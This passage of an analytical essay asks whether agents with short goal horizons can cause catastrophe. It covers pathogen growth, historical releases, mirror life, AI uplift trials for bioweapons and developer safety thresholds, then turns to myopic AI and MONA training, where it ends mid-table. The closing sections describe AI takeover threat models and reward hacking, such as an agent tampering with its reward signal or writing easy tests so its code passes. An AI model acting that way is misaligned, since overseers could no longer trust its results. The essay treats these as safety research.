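
Everyone who catches a contagious disease produces more of the pathogen and may pass it on, so the harm isn't limited by the amount released, whereas the two sides in a nuclear war can't fire more warheads than they have built. A release that directly infects only one person could therefore end up harming a great many.

### Growth from one case

Epidemiologists describe spread by the *reproduction number*, R, which is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. They call each round of infections a generation. If R is 2 and generations are five days apart, then

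new cases in generation n = 2ⁿ

The tenth generation, on day 50, has about 1,000 new cases, and the twentieth, on day 100, has about a million. Whoever released the pathogen has done nothing since the first day. If R is 0.9 instead, the expected total is ten cases, including the first, as with the burning trees.

R matters far more than the number of people infected at the start. At an R of 2, an outbreak that begins with 100 cases is only 33 days ahead of one that begins with a single case. At an R of 0.9, an outbreak that begins with 100 cases still dies out, after about 1,000 cases on average.

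Only three of the roughly 2.1 million cases by day 100 occur by day 7, so an agent that cares only about the first week ignores nearly all the cases it causes. This delay also makes contagion useless for most urgent goals, such as a commander's need to win by tonight. Premise 3 is therefore harder to satisfy with a pathogen than with a missile, unless the first few infections are enough for the agent's purpose.

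### What ends or limits growth

If each case infected two others (an R of 2) and each generation took five days, the thirty-third generation, on day 165, would have more new cases than there are people on Earth. Something therefore has to slow the disease before then.

Chance ends many outbreaks at the start, because R is only an average. Suppose half of all patients infect four people and the other half infect nobody. R is 2, but the first patient has an even chance of infecting nobody. If he does infect four people, the outbreak still ends if all four of their chains die out. The chance q that it ends this way satisfies

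q = 0.5 + 0.5 × q⁴

which gives about 54%. The more that spread depends on a few people, the likelier an early end becomes.

| Who infects whom (R is 2 in each case) | Chance that an outbreak from one case dies out |
|---|---|
| Everyone infects two people | 0% |
| Half infect four, the rest nobody | 54% |
| One in ten infects 20, the rest nobody | 92% |

This protection soon disappears as cases accumulate. Even in the last row, an outbreak with 100 current cases has only about a one in 5,000 chance of dying out by luck.

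If people who recover can't catch the disease again, a larger outbreak slows because each patient meets fewer people who can still be infected. At an R of 2, new cases stop rising once half the population is immune, because each patient then infects one other person on average. Many people are still infectious at that point, so the disease goes on to infect far more than half. The share of people infected by the end, z, satisfies z = 1 − exp(−R × z) if everyone mixes evenly, nobody is immune at first and nobody changes their behaviour.

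| R | New cases in the tenth generation | Share immune when new cases stop rising | Share infected by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 | 17% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 58 | 33% | 58% |
| 2 | 1,024 | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 59,049 | 67% | 94% |

A disease that infected 80% of the world's 8 billion people and killed 1% of those it infected would kill about 64 million.

People usually change their behavior as an outbreak grows. Suppose they avoid enough contact to bring R down from 2 to 0.8. If they start with the tenth generation, on day 50, the outbreak ends after about 6,100 cases in total. If they start with the fifteenth, on day 75, it ends after about 197,000, so a 25-day delay leads to 32 times as many cases. If they return to normal too early, the outbreak can start growing again, since most of them are still susceptible.

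Vaccines reduce the number of susceptible people without making them ill first. At an R of 2, a vaccine that prevents 80% of infections would have to reach about 63% of the population to stop an outbreak from growing without other measures. A drug that prevents deaths but not transmission would leave R unchanged.

Governments have to decide on measures such as mass vaccination before they know how an outbreak will develop. In early 1976, doctors found swine influenza among patients at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. The United States then vaccinated 43 million people. *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* reports that no cases turned up outside the base in the following months, some vaccinated people developed a neurological illness, and the government abandoned the programme. That account comes from one of the programme's advisers, who still defended the decision to vaccinate at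 once. The outbreak may have ended by chance, or the virus may have spread poorly outside a crowded base, but nobody could have been sure of either in February.

### How a disease becomes permanent

A disease can persist permanently after an epidemic runs out of susceptible people, but only if the population gains susceptible people as fast as the disease infects them. New susceptible people can come from births, immunity that wears off, or changes in the pathogen that let it infect people who have already had it.

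In a city of a million people who live for 70 years on average, a disease with an R of 2 that gives lifelong immunity would leave about half the population susceptible in the long run. Births add about 14,300 susceptible people a year and deaths among the susceptible remove half that number, so about 7,100 people catch the disease each year. That is nearly 100 in every five-day generation, enough for the disease to survive most chance drops in transmission. A town of 10,000 would have only about one case per generation, and the disease would soon die out unless visitors kept bringing it back.

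If immunity lasts two years instead of a lifetime, the city has about 250,000 infections a year and the town about 2,500, so the disease could persist in either.

A disease that infects animals can also persist in them and return to people after human cases have been eliminated. Once a disease is established, it is irreversible in the sense used earlier, even if it can be eradicated. Smallpox had no animal host and there was an effective vaccine, yet eradicating it took a worldwide campaign of more than a decade.

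### A landowner's rabbits, 1952

In June 1952 the owner of an estate at Maillebois, in north-western France, infected two wild rabbits with myxoma virus to reduce the number of rabbits on his property. The virus causes myxomatosis, which is mild in its natural South American hosts but kills most European rabbits.

*Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* describes how myxoma virus spread through the wild rabbits of Western Europe, Britain and Ireland. The virus also did serious damage to farms that raised rabbits for meat and fur. Strenuous efforts to stop it failed, and some people helped it spread, for example by deliberately bringing it to Britain in 1953. The wild rabbit population of the United Kingdom fell by an estimated 99%.

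The virus was still circulating and changing more than sixty years later. *Genetic Characterization of a Recombinant Myxoma Virus in the Iberian Hare* describes a form that combines genetic material from more than one virus and infects hares, although the landowner had meant to kill rabbits.

This release is the closest historical match to the argument's four premises. The act was brief and served a local aim, the landowner had the means, and the effects crossed borders and lasted for decades. His mistake, like that of the Starfish Prime planners, may have been a poor forecast rather than a short goal horizon. But the case shows that someone who cared only about his own fields that summer could have caused the same effects.

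### The influenza of 1977

H1N1 influenza stopped circulating in humans in 1957. It reappeared in north-eastern China in May 1977, soon after in the eastern Soviet Union, and then around the world. Most people who fell ill were younger than about 20 to 25, too young to have much immunity from its earlier circulation, and their illness was usually mild. Most of the excess deaths were among older people. Estimates of total excess deaths worldwide vary widely (*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, 2026).

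Influenza viruses change constantly as they pass between people, but this one was almost identical to strains from around 1950, so it had probably spent most of the intervening years in a freezer. *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences* considers a laboratory accident or an escape from a live vaccine trial the most likely explanation. It also estimates from small genetic differences that the virus had been circulating for about a year before anyone noticed, which makes it hard to determine where it was released.

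The vaccine explanation has some circumstantial support. Many samples had a feature typical of the weakened strains used in live-vaccine research. In April 1976, after the outbreak at Fort Dix, experts at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting urged extreme caution about live vaccines made from the new swine strain. According to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, they were responding to reports that several investigators outside Western Europe planned to develop them. That strain was not the one that spread in 1977, so the warning shows only that people were working on such vaccines at the time.

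*The Modes of Evolutionary Emergence of Primal and Late Pandemic Influenza Virus* treats a leak as one possible explanation. It notes that one gene segment resembled that of a 1947 strain, so two viruses may have mixed, which can happen in nature or in a laboratory. It also argues that the laboratory responsible would have admitted it in the 34 years since. This argument is weak, because a laboratory that had started a pandemic would have good reason to keep quiet. A later review, *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention*, describes the theories as unconfirmed. The genetic evidence that the virus had been stored is strong, but no document or witness has established who released it or how.

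Nobody is known to have wanted a pandemic, and if the vaccine explanation is right, the aim was to protect people. Earlier pandemic strains had displaced their predecessors, but the returning virus coexisted with H3N2 influenza, and H1 viruses were still circulating in 2005.

### The anthrax leak of 1979

In April and May 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk fell ill with anthrax after inhaling its spores. Officials first blamed contaminated meat. Soviet and international scientists later traced the outbreak to a nearby military facility that was producing anthrax for weapons. According to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, the leak resulted from a miscommunication about a filter that staff had removed for cleaning.

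*Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting* gives 77 confirmed cases and 68 deaths in 43 days.

Anthrax does not spread from person to person, so the outbreak could not grow beyond the people exposed to the spores. The state weapons programme's accident stayed within one area, while the landowner at Maillebois, with far fewer resources, started an epidemic across Western Europe with two rabbits.

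### Whether evolution limits the worst case

All three cases involved natural pathogens or strains derived from them. People disagree about how much worse a deliberately designed one could be.

One argument for a limit is that a pathogen needs living hosts to spread. If it kills them too fast, they infect fewer others, and milder strains take over. The textbook example is the myxoma virus, which Australian government scientists released in 1950 in a strain that killed an estimated 99.8% of infected rabbits. Within two years somewhat milder strains were dominant, because rabbits that survived longer gave mosquitoes more time to carry the virus to others.

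The same example shows how loose the limit can be. The milder strains still killed 90–99% of infected rabbits, according to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* gives a lower range of 60–95%, but adds that the trend toward milder strains later reversed in some places. As wild rabbits became more resistant, new strains appeared, and some samples from the 1990s killed laboratory rabbits faster than the original virus had. Two years is also 146 generations of infection if they are five days apart, so most of the deaths could come long before a milder strain took over.

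An enormous number of pathogen variants have evolved, and none has killed everyone. This is another argument for a limit, but it is only weak evidence that a much deadlier pathogen is impossible, because natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and deaths bring them no advantage. A designer might also create forms of life that evolution can't reach, since evolution has to proceed by small steps that each survive. Mirror life, described in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), is an example.

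Evolution tests every variant in real hosts, while a designer in a laboratory would have to predict how a new pathogen would behave among millions of people. Most changes to a working organism also make it work less well. It therefore seems likely that a designed pathogen would usually spread less well than its natural relatives, but we can infer little from this about the most dangerous one that a skilled group could eventually make.

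Even a terrible pandemic could fall well short of human extinction. Britain's rabbits survived a 99% fall in their population, and the same fall among humans would leave about 80 million people. Unlike rabbits, humans can isolate themselves, but they also reproduce more slowly and depend on power, medicine and transport that few survivors could maintain.

### Putting a number on the risk

Most published estimates of extinction risk cover all causes together, so they give only an upper limit for pathogens. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects two of them. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average as of March 2026, with about 3 percentage points coming from AI. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk at about one in six in 2020, with about 10 points from AI. Subtracting AI leaves about 2 points on Metaculus and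 nearly 7 for Ord, which cover engineered pandemics, nuclear war and all other causes combined.

Both figures are judgements. Metaculus pools the opinions of many people, which cancels some individual errors but not the ones they share. Ord's number is one author's assessment of the evidence. Forecasters usually earn trust by being right about earlier questions of the same kind, but there are none for human extinction, and a correct prediction of it could not be checked afterwards.

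Counting past events gives more reliable numbers for smaller harms. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events* lists releases and exposures over four decades, and describes Sverdlovsk as the only well-documented accident in a state weapons programme in that time. It adds that there were almost certainly several others, since governments hide such programmes. Such a count probably underestimates accidents and can't show how often one would become a pandemic.

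No deliberate release is known to have caused a pandemic in the past fifty years. As with the decades without nuclear war, we can't use that record to tell one low yearly risk from another. It is also a poor guide to the future if more people become able to do what only a few specialists could do before.

### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about *mirror life*, a hypothetical form of life. Many of the molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves. Known living things build their proteins from left-handed components and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror organism would have all of these reversed.

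Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, as do many of the predators and viruses that keep natural bacteria in check. Adamala and colleagues argue that mirror bacteria could escape much of this recognition, causing lethal infections in people, animals and plants and spreading through the environment like an invasive species. If that is right, the bacteria would keep growing even if people became immune or avoided each other, because they could persist in soil, water and other species. Medicines might protect some patients, but nobody could treat whole ecosystems with them.

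The scientists called their analysis "necessarily uncertain". They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They thought the ability to make one was at least a decade away.

Several of the scientists who warn about mirror bacteria had wanted to make them. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026, MIT Technology Review) describes a 2019 workshop where synthetic biologists, with no immunologist present, enthusiastically recommended the idea for public funding. Some of them changed their minds after specialists in immunity and ecology failed to find the flaw they had hoped for in the argument that mirror bacteria are dangerous. That makes it less likely that they exaggerated the danger out of self-interest, though they could still be wrong about organisms that nobody has observed.

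Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, told Scientific American (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*) that mirror bacteria would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would survive poorly. He compared the proposed restrictions to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime thirty years later.

*Mirror life at the crossroads* (Fujiwara, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) reports a more detailed objection from two symposia in Japan. The evolutionary biologist Chikara Furusawa argued that mirror bacteria would adapt slowly because they could not exchange genes with natural ones, so a strain poorly suited to life outside the laboratory would probably die out before it could improve. He thought the global threat might be relatively low. A physicist in the audience guessed that a single escaped organism would have almost no chance of surviving.

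Both arguments apply best to a fragile organism that escapes once. Adamala and colleagues also worried about repeated accidents and about later versions that people had deliberately made hardier. Many at the first symposium had a professional stake in the question, and most of the researchers resisted any red line that might cover their own work.

Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, take a position between the two camps. They point out that the immune system would not be completely defenceless, because it can make antibodies against some mirror molecules, which already occur in the coats of certain natural bacteria. They also consider whether mirror microbes might already live undetected on Earth, in which case the biosphere may be able to cope with them, though they have no evidence of any. They still conclude that the risks of creating mirror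 organisms far outweigh the benefits, because even a remote chance of an escape matters if it could threaten humanity's existence.

Institutions have mostly followed the warning. In *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), WHO describes catastrophic harm as plausible and expects few treatments to work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board wants international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible, and a UNESCO bioethics committee has called for a precautionary global moratorium. In the United States, the *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, advise putting prevention first and treating medical countermeasures as a limited fallback.

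According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, there is no binding worldwide ban, and many of the existing restrictions don't cover privately funded work. Governments also have to decide how much of the earlier research to restrict. Individual mirror molecules are useful in medicine and can't reproduce, so Britain's Government Office for Science (2025) reported advice to distinguish clearly between them and self-replicating organisms. Scientists agree much less about the steps between the two.

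Some of the uncertainty could be reduced safely. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, reports proposals to test how immune systems respond to mirror molecules without building an organism. But The Straits Times notes that other questions, such as whether mirror bacteria would outcompete natural ones, can't be settled without creating them. Creating them would be irreversible, and little is lost at present by not doing so, because chemists can make mirror molecules for medicine in other ways.

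## Who would carry out such an act, and how much preparation it needs

A critic can accept that brief acts sometimes have vast effects and still doubt premise 4, which holds that an agent sometimes has the means to carry out such an act within its horizon. Catastrophic weapons, such as a mirror bacterium or a nuclear missile, take years of work. The critic can argue that someone who cares only about this week has no reason to begin that work, and so will never have the weapon.

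The objection is right about an agent that starts from nothing. Suppose a project takes 1 unit of effort a day for five years and then gives the agent a benefit worth a million units. An agent that cares only about the next seven days counts a loss of 7 and no gain. It makes the same calculation every day, so it never starts. But if somebody gives it the project with six days of work left, it counts a loss of 6 and a gain of a million, so it finishes the job. Premise 4 therefore depends on how much work remains, regardless of how much has already been done.

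### The last step and the whole project

An agent can be near the end of a long project without having planned it. Someone else may have done the work, as with the commander. A person may also spend years working toward a distant goal and then, in a crisis, stop caring about anything beyond the week.

People can even do the long preparation for short-term reasons. An engineer who thinks only about this week's wages may work on missiles for thirty years if someone keeps paying him. A person or institution with a longer view has to fund the programme, but neither the engineer nor the leader who gives the order needs to share that view.

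| Who acts | What others have already done | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Leader of a nuclear-armed state | Built the weapons, trained the crews, written the plans | One order |
| Captain of the submarine B-59, 1962 | Put a nuclear torpedo on board | A decision on the spot, if others go along with it |
| Landowner at Maillebois, 1952 | Kept the virus in a laboratory | Infecting two rabbits |
| Outsider who starts from nothing | Published the underlying science | Nearly everything |

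In the nuclear case, premise 4 holds for a handful of leaders and perhaps for some officers. Outsiders are very far from having the means, because governments guard the weapons and the materials for making them. No private group is known to have built a nuclear weapon. In the biological case, most states have renounced such weapons by treaty, so few if any leaders have a stock they could order released tonight. An outsider would have to do the whole project, unless the means already existed within reach or a tool shortened the work.

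### Aum Shinrikyo and the 2001 letters

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious group whose leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war. It had money, its own buildings and members with science degrees. From about 1990 it spent several years trying to make biological weapons, but its attempts to use them caused no known deaths. It also worked on chemical weapons, and on 20 March 1995 members released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands.

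Aum had long-term ambitions, but the subway attack also had a much more urgent aim. The group's leaders expected the police to raid their premises within days and apparently hoped to disrupt the raid, which went ahead two days after the attack. The decision to attack therefore fits a horizon of less than a week, although the group could carry it out only because of years of earlier work.

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. US investigators concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had spent much of his career researching anthrax vaccines for the army, and suggested that he wanted to revive support for a troubled vaccine programme. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. The National Academies later found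 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from.

If the investigators were right, the attack took only weeks because the attacker had already spent years working inside an institution. A well-funded group of outsiders had tried to use disease for much longer and failed. Two cases can't establish a rule, particularly because the public hears about attacks that took place but seldom about projects that people gave up. Neither attack came close to a global catastrophe. As with the Sverdlovsk leak, the letters harmed only the people they exposed.

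### How many people could act

Even if hardly anyone would want to commit such an act, it may only take one. If each of n people has the same independent chance p of acting in a given year, then

P(at least one acts) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Let p be 1 in 10,000.

| People who could act | Chance that at least one does in a year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% |
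| 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

Nobody has measured p, and it surely differs between people. Screening can lower it in a group such as missile crews. The table shows how much the number of capable people matters. If p stayed constant, a tool that increased that number from 1,000 to 10,000 would raise the yearly chance from 10% to 63%.

Someone who means well could carry out such an act. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want to serve the common good and can each take a step that affects everyone. If each follows their own judgement, the group takes the step more often than it should, because the person who most overrates its benefits acts. They call this the *unilateralist's curse*. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares it to an auction, where the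 winner may be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

Suppose an action would do 10 units of net harm. Five people independently estimate its value, and their errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10. Each then has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action would do good. If any one of them can act alone, the chance that somebody does is 58%. If three of the five have to agree, the chance falls to 3%. If there are twenty people and any of them can act alone, the chance is 97%.

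The release of the virus at Maillebois fits this pattern. Many French landowners must have wanted fewer rabbits, and people who bred rabbits for meat and fur would have opposed the release, but one landowner could carry it out without anyone else's agreement.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which a person who could act alone gives weight to what the rest of the group thinks. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, disagrees, noting that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. People who defied a consensus have sometimes been right. That objection is weaker when the act is irreversible, because a group that wrongly holds back can usually change its mind later.

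Agreement also does little to correct a mistake that everyone shares. In the example, voting works because the five people err independently. If all five cared only about this summer's harvest, they would all ignore the same later harm. Three of them might then easily agree, which would make the group nearly as dangerous as one myopic person.

### Why there have been so few attacks

Successful biological attacks are very rare. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim says this is partly because most people don't want to commit terrorism, and the few who do seldom have the expertise and resources. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, worries that AI could supply the missing expertise to an ordinary person with murderous intentions.

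Sceptics reply that most of the difficulty would remain even with expert advice. Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that building a bioweapon takes many steps, all of which must succeed. If there are seven steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the whole project succeeds less than 1% of the time. Even if a model helped a great deal with a few steps, the overall chance would still be low.

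The arithmetic assumes one attempt at each step. The last column below allows up to three.

| Chance that one attempt at a step works | One attempt at each of seven steps | Up to three attempts at each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 39% |
| 70% | 8% | 83% |
| 90% | 48% | 99% |

Olvera's figure applies much better to a hurried agent than to a patient one, because further attempts take time, money and materials. That strengthens the preparation objection, since a short goal horizon leaves little time to try again. The steps probably aren't independent, because someone skilled enough to succeed at one is more likely to succeed at the next. A few people would therefore have far better odds than the average.

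Suppose an AI model raised the chance of success at three of the seven steps from 50% to 90%. A project with one attempt at each step would then succeed 4.6% of the time, nearly six times as often as before. Olvera would still be right that almost every such project fails. But with an average of one such project a year, the yearly chance of a success would rise from about 0.8% to 4.5%. Much of the disagreement between sceptics and alarmed observers comes from the difference between AI's effect on one person's chance of success and its effect on everyone else's risk.

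Olvera also argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that although scientists have published instructions for most of the relevant techniques for decades, outsiders lack the tacit knowledge that people gain by practising under a mentor and failing many times. The virologist Michael Imperiale makes a similar point in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. People can't learn from a textbook alone how to work out why an experiment failed and what to change next time. Aum's failure with biological weapons, despite its money and science graduates, lends some support to this view.

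Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, disagree. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they warn that biosecurity professionals may rely too heavily on other people's inexperience. Inexperience is an odd safeguard because no one maintains it and it weakens whenever teaching or equipment improves, which biologists want for good reasons.

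### What happened when novices had AI help

The best evidence on *uplift*, how much more people can do with a tool than without it, comes from a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on laboratory tasks related to producing a virus.

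Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people who had the models came to think them less useful, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

The trial had only nine successes in all, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval puts the AI group's success rate between about a quarter of the internet group's rate and 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. They had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in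 molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

Other measures suggest a modest benefit. The AI group generally got further through the tasks, even though few people finished. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after they had the main result, so it deserves less weight than a planned test.

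The trial was easier than a real project in some ways, because Hong and colleagues supplied an equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, so nobody had to obtain materials or complete a whole project. It was also harder in some ways, because participants had only eight weeks of four-hour sessions and no outside help, while a determined person might take years and ask a friend for help.

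The weak results surprised many people because the same generation of models had done well on written tests. METR (2026), a group that measures AI capabilities, reports that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties. Hindustan Times reports that on one such test, leading experts averaged 22%, novices with AI help 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%. Even allowing for differences between the models, the novices seem to have obtained only part of what a model could offer.

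Earlier studies with human participants show a similar gap between results on paper and in the laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models (2026)* lists them (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). In one, 57 novices working only on computers were about four times as accurate with AI. A laboratory study by Anthropic with eight participants found no evidence that AI helped. A 2024 red-team exercise, in which 15 teams played attackers, found no significant difference either, although it was also done on paper.

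### Wrong advice or clumsy hands

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) later examined the participants' chat records and notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint study by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, which complicates a sceptic's reading of the trial as proof that skill is the obstacle.

At one stage, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having made the right choices before they started the practical work, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded. That is 21% of the 56, which suggests that most people failed because of poor technique, but it is 41% of the 29.

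The higher figure may overstate how much everyone would have gained from better advice, because the 29 who chose correctly may also have been more careful or more able than the rest. Still, bad advice is a weaker barrier than missing skill, because developers are trying to make their models more accurate. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, and expect that future trials could find more uplift.

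No one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, and a newer benchmark gives only indirect evidence. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects up to a point where the scientists had to decide what to do next. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria for a good decision. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely picked the right next one, though a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the knowledge. The benchmark treats the laboratory's actual decision as correct, so it may penalise a sensible alternative.

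### Where developers draw the line

Companies can't wait for an eight-week trial of every model, so they set thresholds and decide whether each new model crosses them. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of its policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background to produce and use a known weapon with catastrophic potential. CB-2 covers novel weapons.

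In 2026 Anthropic revised the definition of its CB-2 threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier definition covered models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the new one, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold looks harder to meet, because a model could save an expert team a great deal of time long before it could replace the experts.

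In its system cards, which report its tests of each model, Anthropic has placed its strongest models between the two thresholds. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. In July it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and it later gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections as Opus 5. It judged that the less capable Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people who could not otherwise make such weapons, but noted its uncertainty.

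OpenAI calls its corresponding level "High". Fortune (2025) reported in June that the company expected its coming models to reach this level and feared they might help people with little scientific training. The following month, OpenAI applied the classification to its ChatGPT agent as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

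Both companies were guarding against a risk they could not rule out. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by an international group of experts, describes the industry's position in the same way. Several developers strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because tests "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). This caution is sensible and consistent with the Active Site result, because a model can fail to help most novices over a summer while its developer remains unable to show that it would never help any of them.

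Developers also have mixed incentives when they make these judgements. Warning about a model can advertise how powerful it is, but finding that it has crossed a threshold can make it more expensive to sell. Outsiders have trouble checking either claim because the companies have good reason not to publish the most sensitive tests.

### Who is closest to the last step

Most public trials have studied novices, but experts may gain the most from AI because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found and blocked scientists using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes one case in which someone asked for help with a grant application for work that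 could have made a virus more dangerous. Someone seeking a grant is planning years ahead, and this person may have meant no harm. Anthropic described its published cases as notable rather than typical.

Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI system has ever started a biological weapons project without human direction.

The preparation objection therefore holds for only one kind of agent, an outsider without access to an arsenal or a dangerous pathogen. About 94% of the novices in the Active Site trial failed the core tasks after eight weeks, even with a laboratory and materials provided, and those tasks were only a fraction of a real project. An outsider who cared about nothing beyond this week would not get close, with or without AI. A tool would have to cut years of work to days to change that, and the trials so far have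 measured far smaller effects. The objection fails for a leader with an arsenal and is weak for someone who works where a dangerous pathogen already exists, because other people's long-term plans have already reduced the remaining work to what fits within a short horizon.

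## Whether a short horizon makes an AI system safe

An AI system might also already have most of the access it needs to cause a catastrophe, because a company has connected it to a laboratory, a power grid or a military network. Proponents of myopic AI mostly worry about a system that hides its aims for months while it gathers power. A short horizon is a much better defence against that kind of system than against one that does all its damage within hours.

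### The case for myopia

A system that counts results only until this evening gains nothing from slowly earning people's trust, and it has little reason to hoard money or computers that it can't use today. Carlsmith adds that a myopic system is more likely to give up power after using it, whereas a system with a long horizon would probably try to keep it.

Holtman expects his short-time-horizon agent, which looks only N steps ahead, to be easier to supervise. A supervisor who sees it rent a warehouse only has to work out what it could do with the warehouse in N steps. The designers also have less to specify. If they attach the wrong reward to events that can only happen in the next century, the agent won't act on the mistake. And if people ever had to fight the agent, they could exploit its short horizon, perhaps by preparing a response that takes more than N steps.

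All of this concerns what the agent aims at, but the agent can still ruin the next century as a by-product of what it does today, like the agent that chose act B.

In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that society could get most of AI's benefits from systems with short-term goals. They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a program that meets its specification. Maximising a company's value over the next decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until the company has tried it.

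Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other uses AI for every job. They doubt that the second firm would have much advantage, because business strategy depends on events too chaotic for anyone to predict well. More computing power greatly improves a weather forecast for tomorrow but hardly improves one for a date next year. If strategy is like weather in this way, an AI with long-term plans to take over the world would have no decisive lead over people helped by AI with short-term goals.

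Part of their evidence was that Swedish chief executives don't score at the very top on the army's cognitive tests. This is weak evidence for a claim about AI, because companies also choose executives for many other qualities. Edelman conceded that this might be the essay's weakest point and that good evidence on the question is hard to find.

Barak and Edelman's argument is about whether AI could take over, and they accept that short-term systems could pose many other risks. A catastrophic act doesn't require a takeover. Designing a pathogen would count as a short-term goal under their definition if somebody could judge the design on its own merits.

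### How MONA trains a system

MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") is a modified form of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, and training strengthens those that led to reward. Ordinarily, an action also gets credit for reward that arrives many steps later. This teaches the system to plan ahead, but it can also teach it to cheat in several steps. For example, David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, said on the podcast AXRP (2025) that an agent may tamper with its own reward signal now because that makes high reward easier to get later.

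MONA rewards each step for its immediate result and for a supervisor's approval, without passing later rewards back to earlier steps. The supervisor can look far ahead, so a step with a worse immediate result can still earn approval if it seems likely to help in the long run.

Suppose a system writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and gets a reward if the program passes the tests. Easy tests make it easier to write a program that passes.

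| | Careful tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
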